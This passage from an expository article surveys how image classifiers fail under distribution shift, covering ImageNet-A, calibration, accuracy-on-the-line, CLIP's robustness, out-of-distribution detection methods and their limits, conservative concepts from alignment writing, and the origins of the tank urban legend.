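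Retraining on some of the new photographs helped less than it usually does on other collections. Barbu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152, using the 113 shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class, and to 50% with 64. The features from earlier layers may not contain enough information to recognise objects in unusual poses.

### Photographs chosen because a network failed

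*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test made up of 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. The team chose 200 ImageNet classes different enough that confusing them would be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.

The researchers downloaded photographs from websites where users had labelled them, and ran two ResNet-50 networks on each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any part of it correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, and picked out the clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 remained after the network filter, 1,452 made the shortlist, and 80 were kept.

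Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of normal photographs in these classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%. This score is low by design because Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the images that similar networks classified correctly, so the results for other networks are more informative. DenseNet-121 also scored 2.2%, ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, scored 28.2%. The team estimates that people score about 90%, based on the graduate students who worked on the collection.

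Many mistakes involved things that often appear near an object. Networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails and feeders with hummingbirds. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, a network's answer changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. Repainting the training pictures to weaken texture had made networks more robust to artificial distortions, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Pre-training on about ten times as many labelled pictures raised accuracy by 9 points.

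Like a search for fooling images, ImageNet-A doesn't show how often a user would encounter such a picture. Its first filter removed about 89% of the dragonfly photographs because a network gave the right answer or came close to it.

### Confidence when accuracy falls

A classifier that loses accuracy on shifted pictures can stay calibrated if its confidence falls by the same amount. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences.

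*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that calibration on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures generally gets worse as the corruption gets stronger. It worsened more slowly in larger models, and in vision transformers and a related design called MLP-Mixer. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports a similar contrast on ImageNet-A, where calibration became much worse in older networks but stayed very stable in the newest ones it tested.

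Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, which complicates this comparison. Even a network that is perfectly calibrated on a large set of photographs will look overconfident on the ones it got wrong, because its accuracy on them is zero but its confidence is not. Older networks that resemble ResNet-50 should therefore look more overconfident on ImageNet-A than on equally difficult photographs chosen without reference to any network. The corrupted pictures avoid this problem, and the newer designs did better on those too.

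### Accuracy on the line

ObjectNet scores rose whenever ordinary ImageNet scores rose, though the gap between them remained. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern across more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on an ordinary test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

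Accuracies cannot exceed 100%, so the team first stretched the scale with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training set | Shifted test set | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures collected in nearly the same way | 0.997 |
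| ImageNet | New pictures collected in nearly the same way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more pictures from the same source changed its accuracy on both tests, but the results stayed on the same line. On such shifts, the ordinary test predicts which of two networks will do better on the other test. But the line lies below the line of equal accuracy, so even the better network is less accurate on the other test than on the ordinary one.

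Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of how a line could arise. The pictures of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions, and the points in each cloud have a spread of $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and moves each centre a distance $\beta$ along a random direction. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

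$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the random movement has little effect and the right-hand side is close to zero. The remaining factor, $\alpha/\gamma$, is the same for every classifier. If it is 0.7, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy gets about 81.5% on the shifted pictures, and one with 99% gets about 94.8%.

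The model also predicts two cases in which the line should break down. In the first, an attacker who knows the classifier can choose a direction that harms it, as in an adversarial example. In the second, noise changes the shape of the clouds, which can affect some classifiers more than others. Miller and colleagues tested the second prediction on CIFAR-10. When they replaced ordinary random noise with noise that varies in the same way as the pictures do, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

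The clearest exception involved tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training pictures. Networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. A network's ordinary score was therefore almost useless for predicting how it would perform there.

These results are compatible with the weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found between ordinary scores and scores on corrupted images, because the copies they compared were almost equally accurate. A line can closely fit a wide range of models and still not predict such small differences.

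### Why CLIP did better

Training on other data can also move models off the line. Miller and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet changed the relationship for camera-trap pictures but not for satellite images. They suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help models with new camera traps but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

CLIP learns to match images from the web with their captions, without training on the labels of a particular benchmark. In zero-shot classification, engineers write a short description of each class, and CLIP selects the one that best matches the picture. On the shifted tests designed for ImageNet classifiers, CLIP models did far better than ImageNet networks with the same accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test.

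Part of the advantage may come from not training on the benchmark's own training set, which has particular patterns and backgrounds. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving CIFAR-10 pictures to networks trained only on ImageNet, which includes the same classes. These networks lost less accuracy on the newly collected pictures than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Two CLIP models were also above the usual line, but only slightly. A concurrent study that they cite found that as a pre-trained model trains further on one benchmark, its accuracy rises but its advantage under shift shrinks.

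There are two possible explanations for the rest. CLIP may have learned more general features from its varied images and captions, so that it recognises a sketched dog even though it has seen few sketches. Or its training set may contain so many sketches, cartoons and photos taken from odd angles that the test images are no longer unfamiliar.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a version of the second explanation. They removed the training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are, then trained new CLIP models on the rest. The new models lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet networks with matched performance. Close copies of the test images therefore cannot explain CLIP's results by themselves.

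The experiment does not rule out a broader form of the explanation. Removing the images most similar to a sketch of a dog may leave sketches of horses, chairs and trucks. A model could learn from these how sketches relate to photographs, then apply that to dogs. It would then be generalising to a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar style, rather than to a new style. Removing every sketch from the training set would be a stricter test. The two explanations can also both be true, since general features may come from varied data.

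*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that the source and amount of training data also strongly affect how well calibrated CLIP models are under shift. Earlier reports of their good calibration had relied mostly on models trained on one collection. Training CLIP further on a benchmark made it more accurate on all the test sets studied but worse calibrated, so a team that adapts such a model may get more correct answers but find low confidence a less reliable warning of errors.

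### Unfamiliar pictures for models trained on the web

A picture is out-of-distribution only in relation to a training set. Researchers can check what ImageNet contains. In a training set of billions of web images, they can search for copies of a test picture, but whether the set contains that kind of picture depends on how they measure similarity. Often the developer hasn't released the training set. A high score on ObjectNet then shows that a model can name household objects in odd poses, but not whether it can classify images unlike those in its training set.

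Barbu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They released ObjectNet without a training set, prohibited anyone from training on it, and put a red border one pixel wide around every picture so that people could find copies in other collections. These measures protect against copying, but other people can still post similar photographs, such as chairs lying on their sides.

Another approach is to create pictures that the web is unlikely to contain, such as the heavily altered images in *LAION-C*. Strong alterations can destroy the information needed to recognise an object, so a low score means little unless people can still do the task. *LAION-C* therefore includes laboratory tests of human viewers. Any published test can end up in a later training set, so its pictures may not stay unfamiliar for long.

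### Animals with an extra leg

Editing a picture of a well-known subject produces an image that is rare on the web but easy for people to understand. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed five vision-language models original pictures and altered versions, like a puma with five legs, and asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right on 100% of the originals but only 25.11% of the altered versions.

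The perfect score on the originals is weak evidence that the models based their answers on the legs, because always answering "yes" would also score 100%. Random answers would be right about half the time, so a score of 25% on the altered pictures means that the models tended to answer according to what is usual for the animal. When the models had to count, about 75% of their answers matched the usual number.

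This resembles a shortcut. In almost every photograph, a model that recognises a puma can correctly answer that it has four legs without counting them, and this approach fails only when someone changes the number of legs.

The background also contributed to the errors. When Vo and colleagues removed it, counting accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, and the share of answers that matched the usual number fell by 41 points. About half of the answers that no longer matched the usual number were therefore still wrong. The models apparently relied on what they knew about the animal and also had trouble counting.

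These models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026, when *CounterCount* proposed a way to diagnose this kind of counting bias in vision-language models.

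## Tests of whether a classifier can recognise an unfamiliar input

Engineers who cannot make a classifier accurate on every unfamiliar picture can try to detect such pictures and pass them to a person. This task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Most research on it concerns semantic shift, where every label the classifier could give is wrong. Detectors usually beat chance on standard tests, but they classify many unfamiliar pictures as familiar, and researchers disagree about whether better scores can fix this.

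### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score for each picture and accepts the picture if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

An early study, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), found that a threshold on softmax probability helped somewhat with unknown objects but did not solve the problem of fooling images.

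The energy score uses the logits $z_c$ before the softmax rescales them:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a softmax confidence of 67%, as do logits of −10, −11 and −12, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The energy score preserves that level, and is 2.41 for the first set and −9.59 for the second. The maximum logit, which is 2 for the first set and −10 for the second, preserves it too.

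The Mahalanobis score uses the features $h(x)$ instead. Engineers compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance relative to normal variation. A feature 5 units from its average adds 25 to the squared distance if its standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if its standard deviation is 5.

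Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of normal pictures pass, then measure the share of OOD pictures that pass. Suppose a classifier gives four normal test pictures confidences of 0.45, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.90, and sixteen others at least 0.98. It gives five OOD pictures 0.95, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.62, 19 of the 20 normal pictures pass (95%), but so do three of the five OOD pictures (60%).

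AUROC is the chance that a random normal picture scores higher than a random OOD picture. In the example, the normal picture scores higher in 90 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, a detector can have a high AUROC and still accept most OOD pictures at the threshold its users choose.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD pictures are, but a detector's usefulness does. If 100 of every 10,000 pictures are OOD, the threshold above correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 495 normal pictures, so only about 7% of the flagged pictures are OOD.

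### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that these scores measure the wrong things. Logit-based scores measure how uncertain the network is about which of its labels to give, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are. Neither measures the probability that the picture came from a different process than the training pictures, and training a network to separate its own classes does not teach it to estimate that probability.

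The Mahalanobis score gave an AUROC of only 0.537 for dogs on a network that classifies airplanes, cats and trucks. A score based on logits cannot recover a difference that is missing from the features, because the network computes its logits from the features. In another test, a small network that classifies cars and trucks gave dogs almost the same range of confidences as trucks.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, any of which could be the correct label, and networks are much less certain about these. Logit-based scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. By contrast, networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about normal photographs, and detection was close to chance. Stripes were one of the worst cases, so this result doesn't show how common the failure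 is.

Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on three OOD collections: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of species. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures, softmax confidence also accepted 66.5% of the OOD pictures on average. The maximum logit, the energy score and entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, each accepted over 60%. These are poor results for a detector. But a score unrelated to whether a picture was OOD would have accepted 95%, so these scores gave some useful information even though they measure the wrong thing.

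The team also asked how well any detector could do with the same features. They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both normal and OOD features, which a real detector would not have. They defined "irreducible error" as 1 minus this classifier's AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD it was over 5% even for the largest network, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. But a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the pictures, so the true irreducible error could be lower.

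Real detectors did worse than this ideal one, partly because most directions in feature space are irrelevant to any particular OOD collection. When Li and colleagues used the OOD pictures to select the relevant directions, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But directions selected for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and species. An engineer cannot make this selection without knowing which unfamiliar pictures will arrive.

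In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reports a similar gap in 19 other test settings. Classifiers trained on labelled examples of both groups reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors fitted only to normal data did not match them. Balachandran traces one surprisingly low AUROC, 0.326, to the supposedly unfamiliar class having been mistakenly included in the training data. Removing that class and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911.

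### Changing the classifier or its training

Outlier exposure adds pictures of other things to the training set and trains the network to be uncertain about them. For $K$ classes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $u$ assigns a probability of $1/K$ to every class, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Hein and colleagues' penalty on noise images had a similar purpose, but outlier exposure usually uses real photographs.

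Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection for most collections of new objects, though not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on covariate-shifted pictures of the original classes, such as corrupted photographs. A designer who wants the network to label a blurry photograph of a dog correctly may decide that better detection of new objects doesn't justify this loss of accuracy.

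An extra class for "anything else" also depends on the examples chosen for it. Li and colleagues' version recognised objects similar to its training examples but missed others. When a class for fooling images was added, new fooling images often still fooled the classifier.

Another approach is to compare the predictions of several networks, called an ensemble, or of several plausible settings of one network's weights, as Bayesian methods do. The entropy $H$ of their average prediction has two parts:

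$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction}) + \text{disagreement}$$

Suppose one network gives a picture 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and another gives the reverse. Their average is an even split, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own entropy is 0.325, and the difference of 0.368 measures their disagreement. If both networks give 50% to each label, the entropy of the average is still 0.693, but the disagreement is zero. A detector that uses only disagreement can therefore distinguish a picture that each network scores as ambiguous from one on which the networks differ.

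Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as normal training data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They applied a Bayesian last layer to a network that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the network's ability to detect unfamiliar pictures fell towards that of a network with fixed weights.

This is a problem for methods that vary only the last layer, since enough data can determine a linear layer almost completely. It may be less serious for ensembles of whole networks. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 had all learned from more than a million pictures, yet two of them disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet photographs. But those photographs showed familiar classes, and networks that share a shortcut can agree on a wrong answer.

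Adding a score based on logits to one based on features helped some networks detect textures, but it gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or photographs of species.

Larger networks and more varied pre-training helped more consistently. On ImageNet-OOD, a test based on softmax confidence accepted 83.2% of OOD pictures as familiar with ResNet-18, but 56.2% with the largest network. Across 54 networks, detection generally improved with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the pre-training data mattered more. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped most. However, the ImageNet-OOD pictures were taken from that larger collection, so they were no longer unfamiliar to those networks. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pre-training is useful but don't think it removes the underlying mismatch.

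### Models that estimate how likely a picture is

Another option is to reject pictures that a density model rates as unlikely. A density model is a generative model that computes $p(x)$, an estimate of how likely a picture $x$ is under the training distribution. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with a density model called Glow. The table gives the average number of bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a more likely picture.

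| Model trained on | Test pictures from the same collection | Unfamiliar test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

Glow assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar pictures in both cases. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value means the model's density for a typical house number is about $10^{994}$ times its density for a typical CIFAR-10 picture. Two other kinds of density model made the same mistake. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

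For a simplified form of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues show that the average and variance of the pixel values, together with the shape of the model's density, can explain the gap. A point can have a high density but look nothing like the data. For example, suppose pictures follow a bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and each coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The density is highest at the picture whose values are all zero, but nearly every random sample lies about 55 units away from it.

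Some researchers therefore check whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. Li and colleagues respond that whether an input is typical depends on the property being checked. The origin is very atypical in its distance from the centre, but typical in its average coordinate, which is close to zero for most samples too.

They also argue that even a perfect density model would not be the best detector. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD depends on the ratio

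$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and the density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal data are single numbers with an average of 0, OOD data have an average of 2, and both have a variance of 1. A model centred on 0 describes the normal data perfectly and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Centring the model far to the left describes them terribly but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, because its density then falls steadily from left to right and the OOD numbers tend to be on the right. On ImageNet features, Li and colleagues found that making a density model fit the normal data less well likewise improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

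Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead attribute the failures to models estimating the densities wrongly. This seems plausible for house numbers. The process that produced CIFAR-10 would almost never produce one, so an accurate model should give it a very low density. The explanation doesn't apply to the example with single numbers, where the model is exactly right.

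Later scores did separate these two collections. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUROC of 0.930 for a method that compares the densities from two models, and reports that its own methods did better. The failure Nalisnick and colleagues found therefore doesn't affect every generative method. Newer models can still fail on other collections. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a kind of image generator, using the error it makes when reconstructing noisy pictures. It did reasonably well on photographs of species but failed badly on textures, because it often reconstructed them accurately despite never having trained on them.

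### When detection is possible

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about where the OOD inputs come from, so in practice it matters which assumptions are realistic. For any fixed detector, someone could choose a set of OOD pictures that the detector mostly accepts.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine whether detection can be learned under several assumptions. They call detection uniformly learnable if a number of normal examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every case the assumption allows. It is non-uniformly learnable if each case needs only a finite number of examples, but no single number is enough for all cases.

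| Assumption about normal and OOD inputs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| They occupy regions that do not overlap | No | No |
| A fixed minimum distance separates the regions | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| The regions do not overlap, and one group's density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| The regions do not overlap, and the normal one is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
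| As in the previous row, and the normal inputs have a density | Yes | No, even if the normal region has a limited size |

In the case with a minimum distance $\tau$, a simple solution is to accept an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. The detector then never accepts an OOD input, and with enough training examples it accepts nearly every normal one.

But "enough" can be an enormous number, since dividing a ten-dimensional cube into cubes a tenth as wide gives 10 billion cubes, and a picture has thousands of dimensions. Measuring distance between features instead of pixels reduces the number of dimensions, but the classifier may remove the separation, as it did for dogs and cats. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do better in practice than the general theory implies because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. They do not establish which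 properties existing methods rely on.

### Why no score is always best

A score that works well for one network may do poorly for another. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores across two network designs, three training methods and four collections of training pictures. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were best for near out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, while scores based on the arrangement of features were more competitive for far ones. With fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured how well a few main directions could reconstruct the features.

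Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. No detector was best for every network. Average AUROC rose with ordinary accuracy at first, but fell slightly for training methods that raised accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending training pictures together.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could partly predict which scores would work. In many trained classifiers, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and these averages align with the class weights in the last layer. The team measured how strongly each network showed this pattern and chose a short list of scores from these measurements, without any OOD pictures for that network. When they fitted the method on one convolutional design and applied it to another, the best score on the list closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest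 single fixed choice and the best available score.

These findings qualify Li and colleagues' criticism. A score can fail because it doesn't suit a network's features, and a different score or some preprocessing may then help. The Mahalanobis score, for example, was unstable on ImageNet until researchers normalised the features. But a score that performs nearly as well as the best available one may still accept many OOD pictures, and no choice of score can recover a difference that the features don't contain.

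### Missing familiar features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on the maximum logit work as well as they do because they respond mostly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones.

Suppose a "dog" logit adds up four features, for fur, ears, a muzzle and a tail, each with a weight of 1. A clear photograph of a dog activates all four at a strength of 2, giving a logit of 8. A bottle activates none of them strongly, so the logit is low and the detector flags it, even without a feature for glass or bottle necks. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that features shrink on unfamiliar images as outputs move towards a constant answer. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, Dietterich and Guyer counted about ten strongly active features for known objects and six for new ones.

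They tested the hypothesis on photographs in which people had outlined the objects, training a network on eight kinds of object and holding back seven others. They blurred only the object in each photograph and recorded how every feature changed, to find the features that depended on the object and not just its background. If new objects have the same effect as blurring, the features that normally raise a logit when a familiar object is present should be weaker in photographs of new objects. Across 857 such photographs, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit.

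The hypothesis led to three predictions. One was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score, because the maximum logit uses only the features relevant to each class. The table gives AUROC for detecting new classes.

| Training and new classes | Maximum logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 new | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 new | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
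| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 new | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 easier new | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 harder new | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The prediction held, although the normalisation problem could also explain some of the Mahalanobis score's poor results.

Another prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look new. Blurring the known objects did lower the AUROC, from 0.671 to 0.540. The last prediction was that training on additional classes would help by giving the network more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 others, then tested both on the remaining ten. The extra training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though they ignored the 80 extra logits when computing the score. Almost any theory would predict that better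 features help, so this result supports the hypothesis less strongly than the blurring experiment does. The result is still useful to engineers who have labelled pictures of other classes.

The hypothesis also predicts failures. If a photograph shows a dog beside an unknown animal, the dog activates all the familiar features, so the detector accepts the photograph as familiar. Checking each object separately would help, but only if the object detector finds the unknown animal. Adversarial changes could raise a logit in the same way. An unfamiliar object can also share many features with a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", because new categories that closely resemble trained ones tend to get a familiar label with high confidence.

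Later work gives the hypothesis some support. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) found that unfamiliar characters, which share strokes with handwritten digits, were harder to detect than noise. Resizing unfamiliar pictures, which left more familiar features intact, made them harder to detect than cropping them did. *COSTARR* (2025) points to the weights of the last layer as a cause. A weight near zero almost removes a feature from a class's logit, so a feature that responds to something unexpected may have no effect on the score. The paper proposes using the features both before and after the network applies these weights.

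Dietterich and Guyer suggest training a general detector for interesting image content. If the detector flagged a region that activated few of the classifier's features, that region might hold a new object. They think that relying on familiarity is probably inherent in learning features from data with no examples of the new classes.

### Conservative concepts

Alignment researchers have proposed making the learned concept itself narrower, so that a system applies a label only to things much like its examples. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, illustrates this with numbers. The positive examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19, and the negative examples are 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it includes −1 and $9^{999}$. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and much narrower. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still,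 but it is not simple and excludes every other number.

The aim is a rule that is simple but labels as few things as possible "yes". In Yudkowsky's smile example, such a rule might require a real human head, which would exclude tiny smileys even though nobody had labelled one. Arbital's other example is an AI asked to make a burrito. Its designers could show it poisoned burritos as counterexamples, but they might forget a poison. A conservative rule would favour burritos much like the safe examples.

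A safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical, so the rule would have to cover the burrito as well as its picture. Because an image classifier has only the pixels, a conservative classifier alone could not solve this problem.

In the discussion, one participant asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives. The reply was that the system has to stay very close to the positive examples because the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. Another comment described the idea as a classifier that penalises false positives heavily, for example 100 times as much as false negatives, and added that anything beyond this should build on methods that detect ambiguity and ask for help. A heavier penalty alone would not lead a learner to narrow the rule "all odd numbers", because that rule makes no mistakes on the seven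 labelled examples.

Arbital also warns that a narrow concept may still contain something dangerous, and that a powerful AI searching for an extreme case might find it. For an ordinary classifier, the more immediate problem is rejecting things its designers would want it to accept. For example, a conservative concept of "cat" learned from photographs might exclude cartoon cats.

*Open-Category Classification* proposes a way to train such a classifier. Besides the usual loss $\ell$ and a penalty $R$ for complicated rules, it adds a penalty $\hat V$ for the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to any known class. In outline, the total is

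$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda R(\theta) + \hat V(f_\theta)$$

A commenter first suggested multiplying the loss by the volume penalty, then noticed that a classifier could make the product zero by labelling every input unknown. Adding the two terms instead avoids this problem.

The volume is hard to measure because there are too many possible inputs to check. Even for grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, there are about $10^{1{,}888}$ possibilities. The post suggests compressing pictures into a shorter list of numbers and sampling that smaller space, but the work still grows exponentially with the length of the list. The post reports no experiments and recommends starting with very small input spaces.

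Even a small volume may not be enough. Nearly all possible pictures are static, so a classifier could greatly reduce its volume by rejecting static while still labelling every dog "cat". Similarly, Hein and colleagues found that their penalties on noise lowered confidence on noise but hardly changed it on photographs of unfamiliar objects.

*Learning a concept using only positive examples* replaces volume with probability. Let $b$ be the distribution of ordinary burritos and $f$ the distribution of those a machine might make. The post defines the machine's "bits of unnaturalness" as

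$$k = \log_2 \max_x \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}$$

No burrito is then more than $2^k$ times as likely to come from the machine as from the ordinary process, so for any non-negative measure of harm, the machine's expected harm is at most $2^k$ times the ordinary process's. With $k = 10$, a danger found in one in a billion ordinary burritos could occur in at most about one in a million of the machine's.

The post lists several problems, including that a strict limit might prevent harmless new recipes and that many individually acceptable burritos could form a very unnatural sequence. A commenter added that a limit on expected harm doesn't show how much benefit the machine might give up.

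The guarantee also requires an accurate $b$, which a system would have to learn from examples. If its estimate were as wrong as Glow's estimates for house numbers, $k$ could be low for something the ordinary process almost never produces.

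## Case reports of classifiers that learned the wrong cue

OOD detectors flag unfamiliar pictures, but a classifier can also use a misleading cue in pictures that look ordinary. The best-known example, a story about army tanks, probably never happened. Most of the better-documented cases come from medicine.

### The tank story

In the version Yudkowsky told in 2008, US Army researchers collected 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of them, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tested the network on its own photographs, and the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky added that the story might not be true.

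In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the tank story and looked for a first-hand source. The versions disagree on almost everything, including the date (the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War) and the misleading cue (the clouds, the shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed). The citations lead back only to other retellings, such as a 1992 article in which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus call the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year without calling it a legend.

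The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin suggested to the speaker that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not mention anyone checking this.

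Branwen thinks the speaker was presenting work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Their program first removed overall brightness from the photographs, so it may not have been able to make this mistake. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well and that the Army then classified the final reports, which would explain why nobody published a rebuttal.

Branwen concludes that the story probably didn't happen the way people tell it. The link to Kanal and Randall is a guess, and Fredkin was describing something that happened half a century earlier. But a real failure this striking would probably have left at least one first-hand account. Aligned AI's demonstration with tanks and bright skies shows that a network can make such a mistake, but it doesn't show that an Army network did.

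A similar story concerns a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the presence of snow. This network did exist, but Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately made it flawed. They were testing LIME, a method for showing what influenced a classifier's answer, and wanted to know whether people would notice the fault. According to Branwen, almost everyone noticed it after seeing the explanations, and their trust in the network fell. AI Futures' *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* advises against using either story as an example of a real-life failure.

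### Pneumonia and the hospital

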